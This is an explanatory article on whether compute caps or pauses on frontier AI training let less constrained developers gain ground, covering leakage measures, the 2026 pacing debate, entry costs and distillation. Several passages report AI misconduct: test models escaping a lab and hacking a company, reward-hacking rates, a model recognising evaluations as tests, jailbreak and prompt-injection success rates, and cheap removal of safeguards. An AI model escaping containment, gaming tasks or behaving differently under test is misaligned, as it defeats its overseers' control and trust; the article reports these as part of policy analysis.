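# Do compute caps or pauses on frontier AI training bring in less constrained developers?

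## What a compute cap or a pause restricts, and what leakage means

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. As the model works through its data, these operations adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Compute means the chips, the data centres that hold them and the electricity they use. A compute cap is a rule that forbids training with more than a set amount of compute, or that limits how much compute a developer may use for training and research. A pause is a rule or agreement that stops frontier training for a time. Frontier training is training meant to produce models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones.

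People who favour such restrictions want time for safety work to catch up with what the models can do. But a restriction binds only some developers, called covered developers. A common objection is that less constrained developers, those who are not bound by the restriction or who work under weaker safety rules, would move in. Leakage is the progress that these developers make because of the restriction and that offsets part of the progress it prevents.

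### Why the rules aim at compute

For more than a decade, training with more compute has produced better models, predictably enough for developers to plan around. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, with human talent needed for all three. According to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the previous one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models.

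Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 20,000 chips working for about 145 days. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

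Such an installation is hard to hide, and its owner can refuse access or disconnect it. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that a chip doing one user's work can't do another's at the same time. Ideas are harder to restrict, because many people can use the same idea at once and anyone who has downloaded a paper can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is even harder to govern, because rules about what researchers may think about or whom they may work with raise civil liberties concerns. Chips are easy to count, and very few firms can make the advanced ones. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, chips first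 made for rendering graphics that developers now use to train AI.

These advantages have limits. A satellite image may show a data centre, but not which model someone is training there. Some specialised models need little compute and may still be dangerous. Most of the advantages also disappear once a model is finished, because a single copy runs on relatively few chips and thieves can steal the weights. Sastry and colleagues' main reason for regulating development as well as use is that regulators cannot reliably find every place where a finished model runs.

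### Four kinds of restriction

"Slowing down AI" can refer to rules that act at different points. These rules mostly don't restrict inference, the running of finished models to serve users or do work. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains for a general audience that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people would go on using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

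The simplest compute cap limits the compute used in a single training run, for example to 10^26 FLOP. A developer may still do as many smaller runs and experiments as it can pay for. Sastry and colleagues discuss, but do not endorse, one way to build such a cap into hardware, which is to physically limit the networking between chips so that a developer cannot join enough of them into one very large machine. Capability can still rise under a fixed FLOP cap, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations.

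A second kind of cap limits the share of compute a developer spends on research. Frontier companies use many of their chips for experiments that test new methods before any large run begins. A rule might let a company with 100,000 chips use at most 20,000 for such experiments and require it to leave the rest for customers. The closest published proposal comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) suggests that if automated AI research passes a danger threshold, the government should give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. A cap on research compute slows the search for better methods but may not affect the largest run. It also restricts some inference, because finished models do a growing share of the research.

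A pause stops frontier training altogether, for anywhere from a few weeks to perhaps a decade. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States and China to agree on a pause of a couple of years, with measures against cheating, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers proposes a longer pause. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, for perhaps ten years. Long pauses raise the problem of overhang, the unused ability to advance quickly that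 builds up while training is stopped and that developers can use when it resumes. Halting the production of training chips would remove one source of overhang.

Under a release delay, developers train as fast as they like, then hold the finished model back for testing. This restricts deployment but not training, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. Pacing means delaying when developers reach given capabilities, without necessarily stopping training. A release delay still affects leakage, because outsiders cannot learn from a model they cannot yet query. Some proposals fall between a release delay and pacing, such as a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one.

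### Leakage and how to measure it

AI development counts as leakage only if the cap or pause caused it. If a foreign company trains a model it would have trained anyway, that is not leakage, even if the model is unwelcome.

Leakage can happen in four ways. A firm or government that had stayed out of frontier training may see a gap and find the money to enter; one large data centre cost up to several billion dollars in 2024. An existing developer may catch up faster than it would have without the rule, for example by gaining customers, staff or chips that would have gone to the covered developers. A covered developer or its researchers may move their work to a country where the rule does not apply. Or work may continue covertly inside the restricted area, in a data centre that inspectors have not found or disguised as a permitted job. Large fines might deter a covert project but have no effect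 on a foreign entrant, so it matters which kind of leakage a critic means.

Climate policy already has a measure of leakage. When a country taxes carbon, some factories move abroad, and fuel gets cheaper elsewhere because that country burns less of it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defined carbon leakage in its 2007 assessment as the rise in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the cut inside them. It reported that most economic models put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at 5 to 20%. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found a range of 5 to 25%, with a mean of 14%, for policies without a carbon charge at the border. All these figures come from models rather than measured emissions.

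The same ratio works for AI, with months in place of tonnes. Suppose covered developers would reach some dangerous capability in January 2028 and the nearest outsider would reach it seven months later, in August, which is about the gap ChinaTalk estimates between American and Chinese developers. A restriction delays the covered developers by twelve months, to January 2029. Leakage is 3/12, or 25%, if the outsider reaches the capability three months sooner than it otherwise would have, and −25% if it does so three months later.

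| Leakage | Outsider arrives | First to arrive | Delay in first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | May 2028 | Outsider | 4 months |
| 0 | August 2028 | Outsider | 7 months |
| −25% | November 2028 | Outsider | 10 months |
| −50% | February 2029 | Covered developers | 12 months |

The dates are invented, but the zero-leakage row shows that an outsider can get there first without speeding up if the restriction lasts longer than the lead, the time by which the most capable developers are ahead of those behind them. A tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, so emissions can simply be added up, but with a dangerous capability it may matter a great deal who has it first and how careful they are. A low leakage rate is therefore reassuring only if the lead is also long enough.

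The analogy fails more seriously over the sign of the effect, because slowing the leader can also slow its followers. Knowledge in AI spreads from leader to follower, a process called diffusion, and a follower who depends on it slows down when the leader does. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers benefit from following, since they can adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven and can practise distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation and similar techniques are worth about six months of progress, ChinaTalk reasons, American companies that held each model back for six more months would deprive Chinese developers of roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two might hardly change.

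Climate policy has a milder version of this effect. The 2007 assessment noted that leakage would shrink if low-emission technology spread abroad. In AI, the capability itself spreads, rather than a remedy. Whether AI leakage is positive or negative therefore depends on whether outsiders gain more from the chips, customers and staff that a restriction frees than they lose by having less work to copy.

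### The dispute of 2026

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter that asked every AI developer to stop training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months or longer.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competitive pressure is why no company or country slows down alone, which is the worry about leakage. They did not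 ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signer from Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed too. On 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and an attempt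 at agreement with authoritarian governments. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He also wanted the United States to keep its export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes the essay's range of possible international agreements, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses up to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei judged much harder to get.

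Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. President Trump rejected it the next day, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and that he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. His concern is close to the reverse of the entry problem, because he expected regulation to keep newcomers out.

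Beijing responded on 14 September. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society described China's difficulty more usefully in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting China's access to frontier compute.

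On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work and an independent board committee, and to appoint an external auditor. The accord does not limit compute or the speed of training. It has no penalties or enforcement mechanism (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*), although its text says that turning the steps into law may make sense.

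On 30 November, Amodei outlined such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar said that slowing down was not enough, as quoted the same week in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

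## The view that restriction lets less careful developers in

Two groups that agree on little else expect a cap or pause to help developers it doesn't cover. Trump and his allies fear that the United States would lose its lead over China. Some safety researchers, who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, fear that the most careful developers would fall behind the least careful. Much of the same evidence is relevant to both concerns.

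### The case as its holders put it

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said that winning the AI race with China would itself help to address the risks, according to Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. The next day he complained online of a conspiracy against AI and data centres, writing that "the only one that is happy about it is China," according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*. After dinner with Amodei on 27 September, he still argued that strict rules could let China overtake the United States, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*.

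In June David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, warned against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He said in an interview covered in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks criticised what he saw as too many data-centre bans and too much enthusiasm for government approval of models in America's reaction to AI, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." In the same post, quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he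 said the rest of the world "won't play by our rules".

Kimi K3 strongly suggests that the American lead is short, but it is poor evidence of leakage because Moonshot built it while no American cap or pause was in force. Marcus argues similarly in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but not because the United States has too much regulation.

In September, Sacks took a different position, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic should "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for Washington if they found their unreleased models frightening. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he says the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and notes their claim that their lead is widening. This is hard to reconcile with his position in June, since a voluntary slowdown loses as many months as a compulsory one. He could answer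 that the lead had grown since June, but then his objection depends on the size of the lead and would not apply to every restriction.

Safety researchers made an earlier version of this argument. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had previously worked on alignment at OpenAI, considered a pause on large training runs in the West that did not limit the production of new chips. He thought its effect on catastrophic risk would be ambiguous, because developers might catch up faster afterwards with the extra hardware and some of the work would move to places with laxer rules. He expected an American pause to slow AI materially, but couldn't say whether later catch-up growth would cancel 10%, 50% or 90% of the delay.

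Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in the same year that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, including chip production and research on better algorithms. He worried that campaigning for this would instead produce a partial pause. Only some countries might pause, and many researchers might then move to the others. Or the rules might have so many loopholes that they worked as an honour system, in which people worried about the risks left AI development while less worried people carried on.

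Karnofsky thought a US congressional moratorium on training runs above the current frontier would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and none abroad, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. He would have opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel. He held both opinions with little confidence. His worry was about how restrictions are designed, so it only partly supports people who cite the entry problem against caps in general.

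Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, where he led the rewriting of its safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says it is not good to get responsible actors to "unilaterally slow down when others won't". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to certain safeguards whatever its rivals did, but the current one makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted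 in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic would lose a great deal of money in a unilateral pause, which is a reason to treat its argument with some suspicion, but not to think it false. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for the company to admit such constraints than to leave in place promises it would break.

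### How a cap could make entry pay

Suppose a government forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the next generation of models would have needed 10^27. A developer covered by the rule can still lawfully build an equally capable model, but must first find methods that get ten times as much out of each operation. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about two years, during which the developer has to pay for researchers and experiments. The cap therefore makes further capability more expensive, and a covered developer can't sell it until it finds those methods.

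Under a cap or pause, customers still want more capable models. They can keep using existing ones, so a developer outside the restrictions can charge only for what its model does better, but no one else is selling those improvements. Some workplace evidence suggests that people get around restrictions on tools they want. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. Breaking an office rule is much easier than training a frontier model, so the survey bears on the demand for a forbidden model and not on anyone's ability to supply it.

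Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) points out that each new capability can help a company justify future funding rounds, infrastructure spending or a stock-market listing. If developers covered by a cap or pause have no new capabilities to show, some investment may go to developers that aren't covered, and so may staff who want to work on the most advanced systems. But a cap on training might free few chips for other developers, because a company that can't use its chips for a large run can use them to serve customers.

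The argument's last step is that the developers who hold back are the careful ones. This follows for a voluntary pause, which binds only the companies that choose it. An American law would instead bind every developer in the country, including any that would never have paused by choice, but not foreign developers, however careful. Karnofsky feared an intermediate case, an honour system in which the law covers everyone but only the conscientious obey.

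Automated research could make developers that hold back fall further behind. Rodriguez reasons that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its rivals gain about a month. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies might do several months' worth of research in that time.

A cap can turn a losing project into a profitable one, as in this example with invented figures. The next model needs 10^27 FLOP of compute, which would cost the leading developer $1 billion. An outsider with worse chips and more expensive electricity would pay $2 billion for the same compute, plus $1 billion for staff, data and experiments, or $3 billion in total. Without a cap, the leader sells a similar model, and the outsider earns $2 billion from customers after the cost of serving them, so it loses $1 billion. With a cap, the leader can't train the model, and the outsider earns $4.5 billion,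 a profit of $1.5 billion.

| Outsider's accounts, in billions | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings from customers | $2.0 | $4.5 |
| Training compute | −$2.0 | −$2.0 |
| Staff, data and experiments | −$1.0 | −$1.0 |
| Profit | −$1.0 | +$1.5 |

The outsider's costs are the same in both columns, but its earnings change enough that it could pay up to 3.5 times the leader's price for compute and still break even. Entry would be unprofitable if those earnings stayed below $3 billion. This could happen if large customers refused to trust the outsider, governments banned its model, or covered developers used better methods to reach the same capability sooner than expected. Publishing the model for anyone to run could also reduce the outsider's earnings, because other firms could then sell access to it. The example leaves out how the leader responds, which formal models of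 racing include.

The example also assumes the outsider wants a profit. A government that wants a frontier model for its army or its prestige may pay for one at a loss. The project counts as leakage only if the cap changed the government's decision, perhaps by showing that it could take the lead.

### What entry costs

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million to train. That comes to roughly $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, the leader's price in the example. At that price, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1 billion. This is only a rough guide to the cost of a frontier run in 2026, because chips get cheaper and runs get larger.

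The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work rather than the final runs of released models. A newcomer could avoid some of that spending by reading published research, but would still have to learn how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months and which of many methods work at that scale. If the outsider in the example had to spend $5 billion on research instead of $1 billion, it would lose $2.5 billion even with the cap in force.

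This makes a new entrant unlikely, except for a very rich company or state. The developers best placed to gain from a cap have already paid much of the cost of entry and are a few months behind the leaders. They include Meta and xAI in the United States, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Opinions differ on whether the Chinese companies could take the lead. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and the vast amounts of data that a competitive frontier model needs. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, thought that China might well have very good models it had not shown anyone.

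### Where developers could move

Developers covered by a restriction might also move abroad. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned in August that excessive restrictions could drive investment and capital out of the United States, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion piece against the employees' letter, says that Europe's best founders almost always move to the United States because European regulation is so hostile. That is an exaggeration, but founders do move, partly because of the rules.

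They have been moving to the United States, however, and it isn't obvious where they would go from there. In 2023 a reader asked Christiano which laxer places were ready to take the talent and hardware, since Silicon Valley was already close to the laxest place on Earth for technology. Christiano answered that once the West paused, any country that had not paused would be laxer. He was right that such a country would be laxer, but it would also need somewhere to do the training.

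Few countries have much computing capacity for AI. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, only 30 of which had centres with GPUs. Gomes also cites 2025 data from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU-cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving about a tenth for the rest of the world. If American developers all tried to leave at once, they would have to fit the work of three-quarters of the world's capacity into that tenth, which other users already occupy.

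Part of that tenth is in the European Union, which is stricter than the United States. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on the developer. China has more capacity, but an American company that moved its frontier research there would face obstacles from both governments. That leaves places such as Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies already rent the best American chips in cloud data centres, as NDTV reported in September. A single company might find enough capacity there for one large run, which matters if one run is enough to produce a dangerous model. If many companies moved, they would need new data centres, and probably American chips to put in them.

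Relocation looks like a slow form of leakage. A one-year pause would probably end before anyone had finished building data centres abroad, but a ten-year pause would give other countries both the time and a strong reason to build them. Researchers can move sooner, and a few hundred experienced ones could considerably shorten another developer's path to the frontier even if no chips moved.

### Whether the likely entrants take less care

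The objection also assumes that the outsiders who would gain are less careful than the developers they would replace, and there is some independent evidence on this. The most detailed ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Developer | Base | Grade | Score |
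|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 |

The three leaders average 2.3, Meta and xAI average 1.0, and the three Chinese developers average 0.7. The premise therefore holds when leaders are compared with followers, but much less well when American developers are compared with Chinese ones. Two of the three Chinese companies scored above xAI, and on current harms Z.ai and Alibaba also scored above Meta. A voluntary pause by the top three would favour developers with much lower grades, some of them American. An American law would also restrict xAI and Meta, so the main beneficiaries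 would be the Chinese companies and Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral about pauses, since it published the 2023 letter that asked for one. Its index also rewards disclosure, and a company may do more than it publishes. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to its survey, which may have lowered their grades. Moonshot, perhaps the Chinese developer most likely to gain from a cap, has no grade. But the institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, had already found a substantial gap between the top three and the next tier, whose companies lagged in assessing risks, in the completeness of their safety frameworks and in protecting whistleblowers.

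Tests of the models roughly support this view, with some exceptions. The safety company Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, in 0.8% of cases, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists models from Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst, but also models from the American chip company Nvidia. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's small Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. Two of Google's newest models resisted best, while the attack succeeded against one of Nvidia's 94.3% of the time. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, so whether a company publishes its models' weights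 predicts these results better than its country does.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a larger national difference when it tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is part of a government that wants American models to win, and DeepSeek has released newer models since, but the choice of test alone can't explain a gap this large.

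Safety practices also differ among the Chinese companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products and some means of responding to incidents. In December 2025 the institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Seven months later Z.ai still got an F in that area, as did every other developer outside the top three.

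The Chinese government may matter more than any single company. According to the 2026 index, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework, and the reviewers criticised their complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". Because the companies defer in this way, strict standards from Beijing could change the conduct of all three at once if they were enforced. The standards would have to cover catastrophic risks to answer the safety researchers' worry.

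Even an entrant as careful as the leaders could do more lasting harm if it publishes its weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such a suspension is possible when a model runs only on computers its developer controls or supervises. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the model's release. Once a developer publishes weights, as Axios notes, companies and governments can download the model, modify it and run it themselves. Nobody can recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples are enough to remove a model's safeguards within minutes, as Gomes reports. Researchers have also removed a closed model's safeguards through its developer's own customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than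 20 cents, but the developer can shut down that service.

Meta says it is becoming more cautious as it catches up. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in September that alignment could become "the gating factor for scaling" as the company approached the frontier (quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*). If other followers also became more cautious, today's ratings would overstate the danger they would pose when they reached the frontier. But Wang's post is a statement of intent, and the leaders have not kept all of theirs. According to the institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared a danger line, and some cited competitors as the reason. No developer scored above D+ for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

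The leaders' care may also depend on what entrants do. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that included saying so publicly. Under that clause, a careless entrant could lead OpenAI to lower its standards, as well as adding a dangerous model of its own. A restriction that covered OpenAI's training but set no minimum for its safeguards would not prevent this. OpenAI can also take risks without a rival's example. Rodriguez recounts that outside testers told the company they could not establish whether Astra was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of their tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

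## The view that trailing developers slow down when the leader does

The entry argument assumes that an outsider's costs stay the same whether or not the leaders keep going. Several analysts dispute this, because the diffusion of the leaders' advances lets developers behind the frontier make part of their progress for much less than the leaders paid. If they are right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, and the United States would lose fewer months of its lead than the slowdown lasted.

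Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison overstates their dependence, since Chinese developers have chips, researchers and ideas of their own. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate the capabilities China develops itself from those that come from the United States. They think the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, which may be quite different from today's.

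### How far its supporters go

A week after the employees' letter of July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed limits that the US government could impose without waiting for China. If American companies had weaker models, Chinese companies would have less to distil, and anyone who stole algorithms or weights would get worse ones. The group expects domestic pacing to gain a year or so at most. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

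ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. It takes this as a reason for the United States to regulate even without an agreement with China.

Scott Alexander makes a narrower case in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. The safety laws under discussion when he wrote, which mostly required companies to test their models and disclose their policies, might add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. An American company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could then train one about 9.8 times the size. By his conversion of compute into time, a 2% loss of compute would shorten the lead by three to six days.

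Alexander's calculation is a good answer to people who say that audits and disclosure will lose the race. It is of little use for judging a pause, which could cause months of delay. He writes that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, but he doesn't argue that China would slow down if America did.

In August, MTS Live's *America First* pointed out that the same people sometimes believe both that Chinese models depend on American ones for their progress and that China would race ahead if American progress slowed, two beliefs that are hard to reconcile. The post describes its own case for unilateral pacing as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American models.

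### What followers get from the leader

Distillation, a common and often legitimate technique, has had the most attention. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and they can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the original model and how often.

Copying the leader's model saves a follower money because of how the leaders now train. They have no stronger model to copy and have nearly exhausted the text on the internet, so they rely more and more on reinforcement learning. A model tries a task, such as a hard mathematics problem, many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Hindustan Times reports that American firms spend more than half their computing resources on such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can avoid paying for all the failed attempts by collecting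 the leader's finished answers and training on those.

An experiment by DeepSeek shows how well distillation can transfer a skill. The company trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because the examples came from DeepSeek's own model, the experiment doesn't show how much any Chinese company has taken from an American one. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says that a model benefits less from distillation when it is much smaller than the model it learns from, so a shortage of chips also limits what a developer can copy.

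ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. It counts distillation as one way to do this and adopting methods that the leader has already shown to work as another. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* calls the latter a "four minute mile" effect, because once one lab has a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put their effort into reproducing it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several labs likewise followed OpenAI after it released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering.

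A leader's success can also show others what to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source in China who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

Trailing developers can also save money by waiting to buy training material. Specialist firms sell datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks for a model to attempt and a way to grade the result. Leading labs pay a premium for the newest ones, and the sellers often offer them to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical labs, one of which waits and buys the same material for a tenth of the price. That lab gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else.

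Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers, and researchers talk informally. Chinese engineers can also use American models as tools, for instance to write training code, without copying anything from them. Theft could matter more than any of these, because a thief who has a model's weights has the whole model and doesn't need to distil it. According to IFP, well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights, and AI companies can't stop them.

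A slowdown would affect these channels differently. New models to distil and new methods to imitate would arrive later. Cheap second-hand data would become scarcer if the leaders bought less new data. But staff might move more often, since a pause would give ambitious researchers a reason to leave. The supply of chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent depends little on how fast American models improve.

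The AI Futures Project thinks the risk of theft could even be a reason for the leader to slow down. If American companies race to build superhuman AI before they can protect it, China might steal it almost immediately. A slower company that spent the extra time on security could have a longer lead once it built superhuman AI. This only works if the company improves its security, which a limit on training doesn't by itself require.

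### How far behind Chinese developers are

Many discussions start from an Epoch AI comparison of American and Chinese models, which uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many tests. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

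That comparison covers models released up to December 2025. Estimates from 2026 differ more. According to NDTV, the UK AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and warned that it might grow to nine months.

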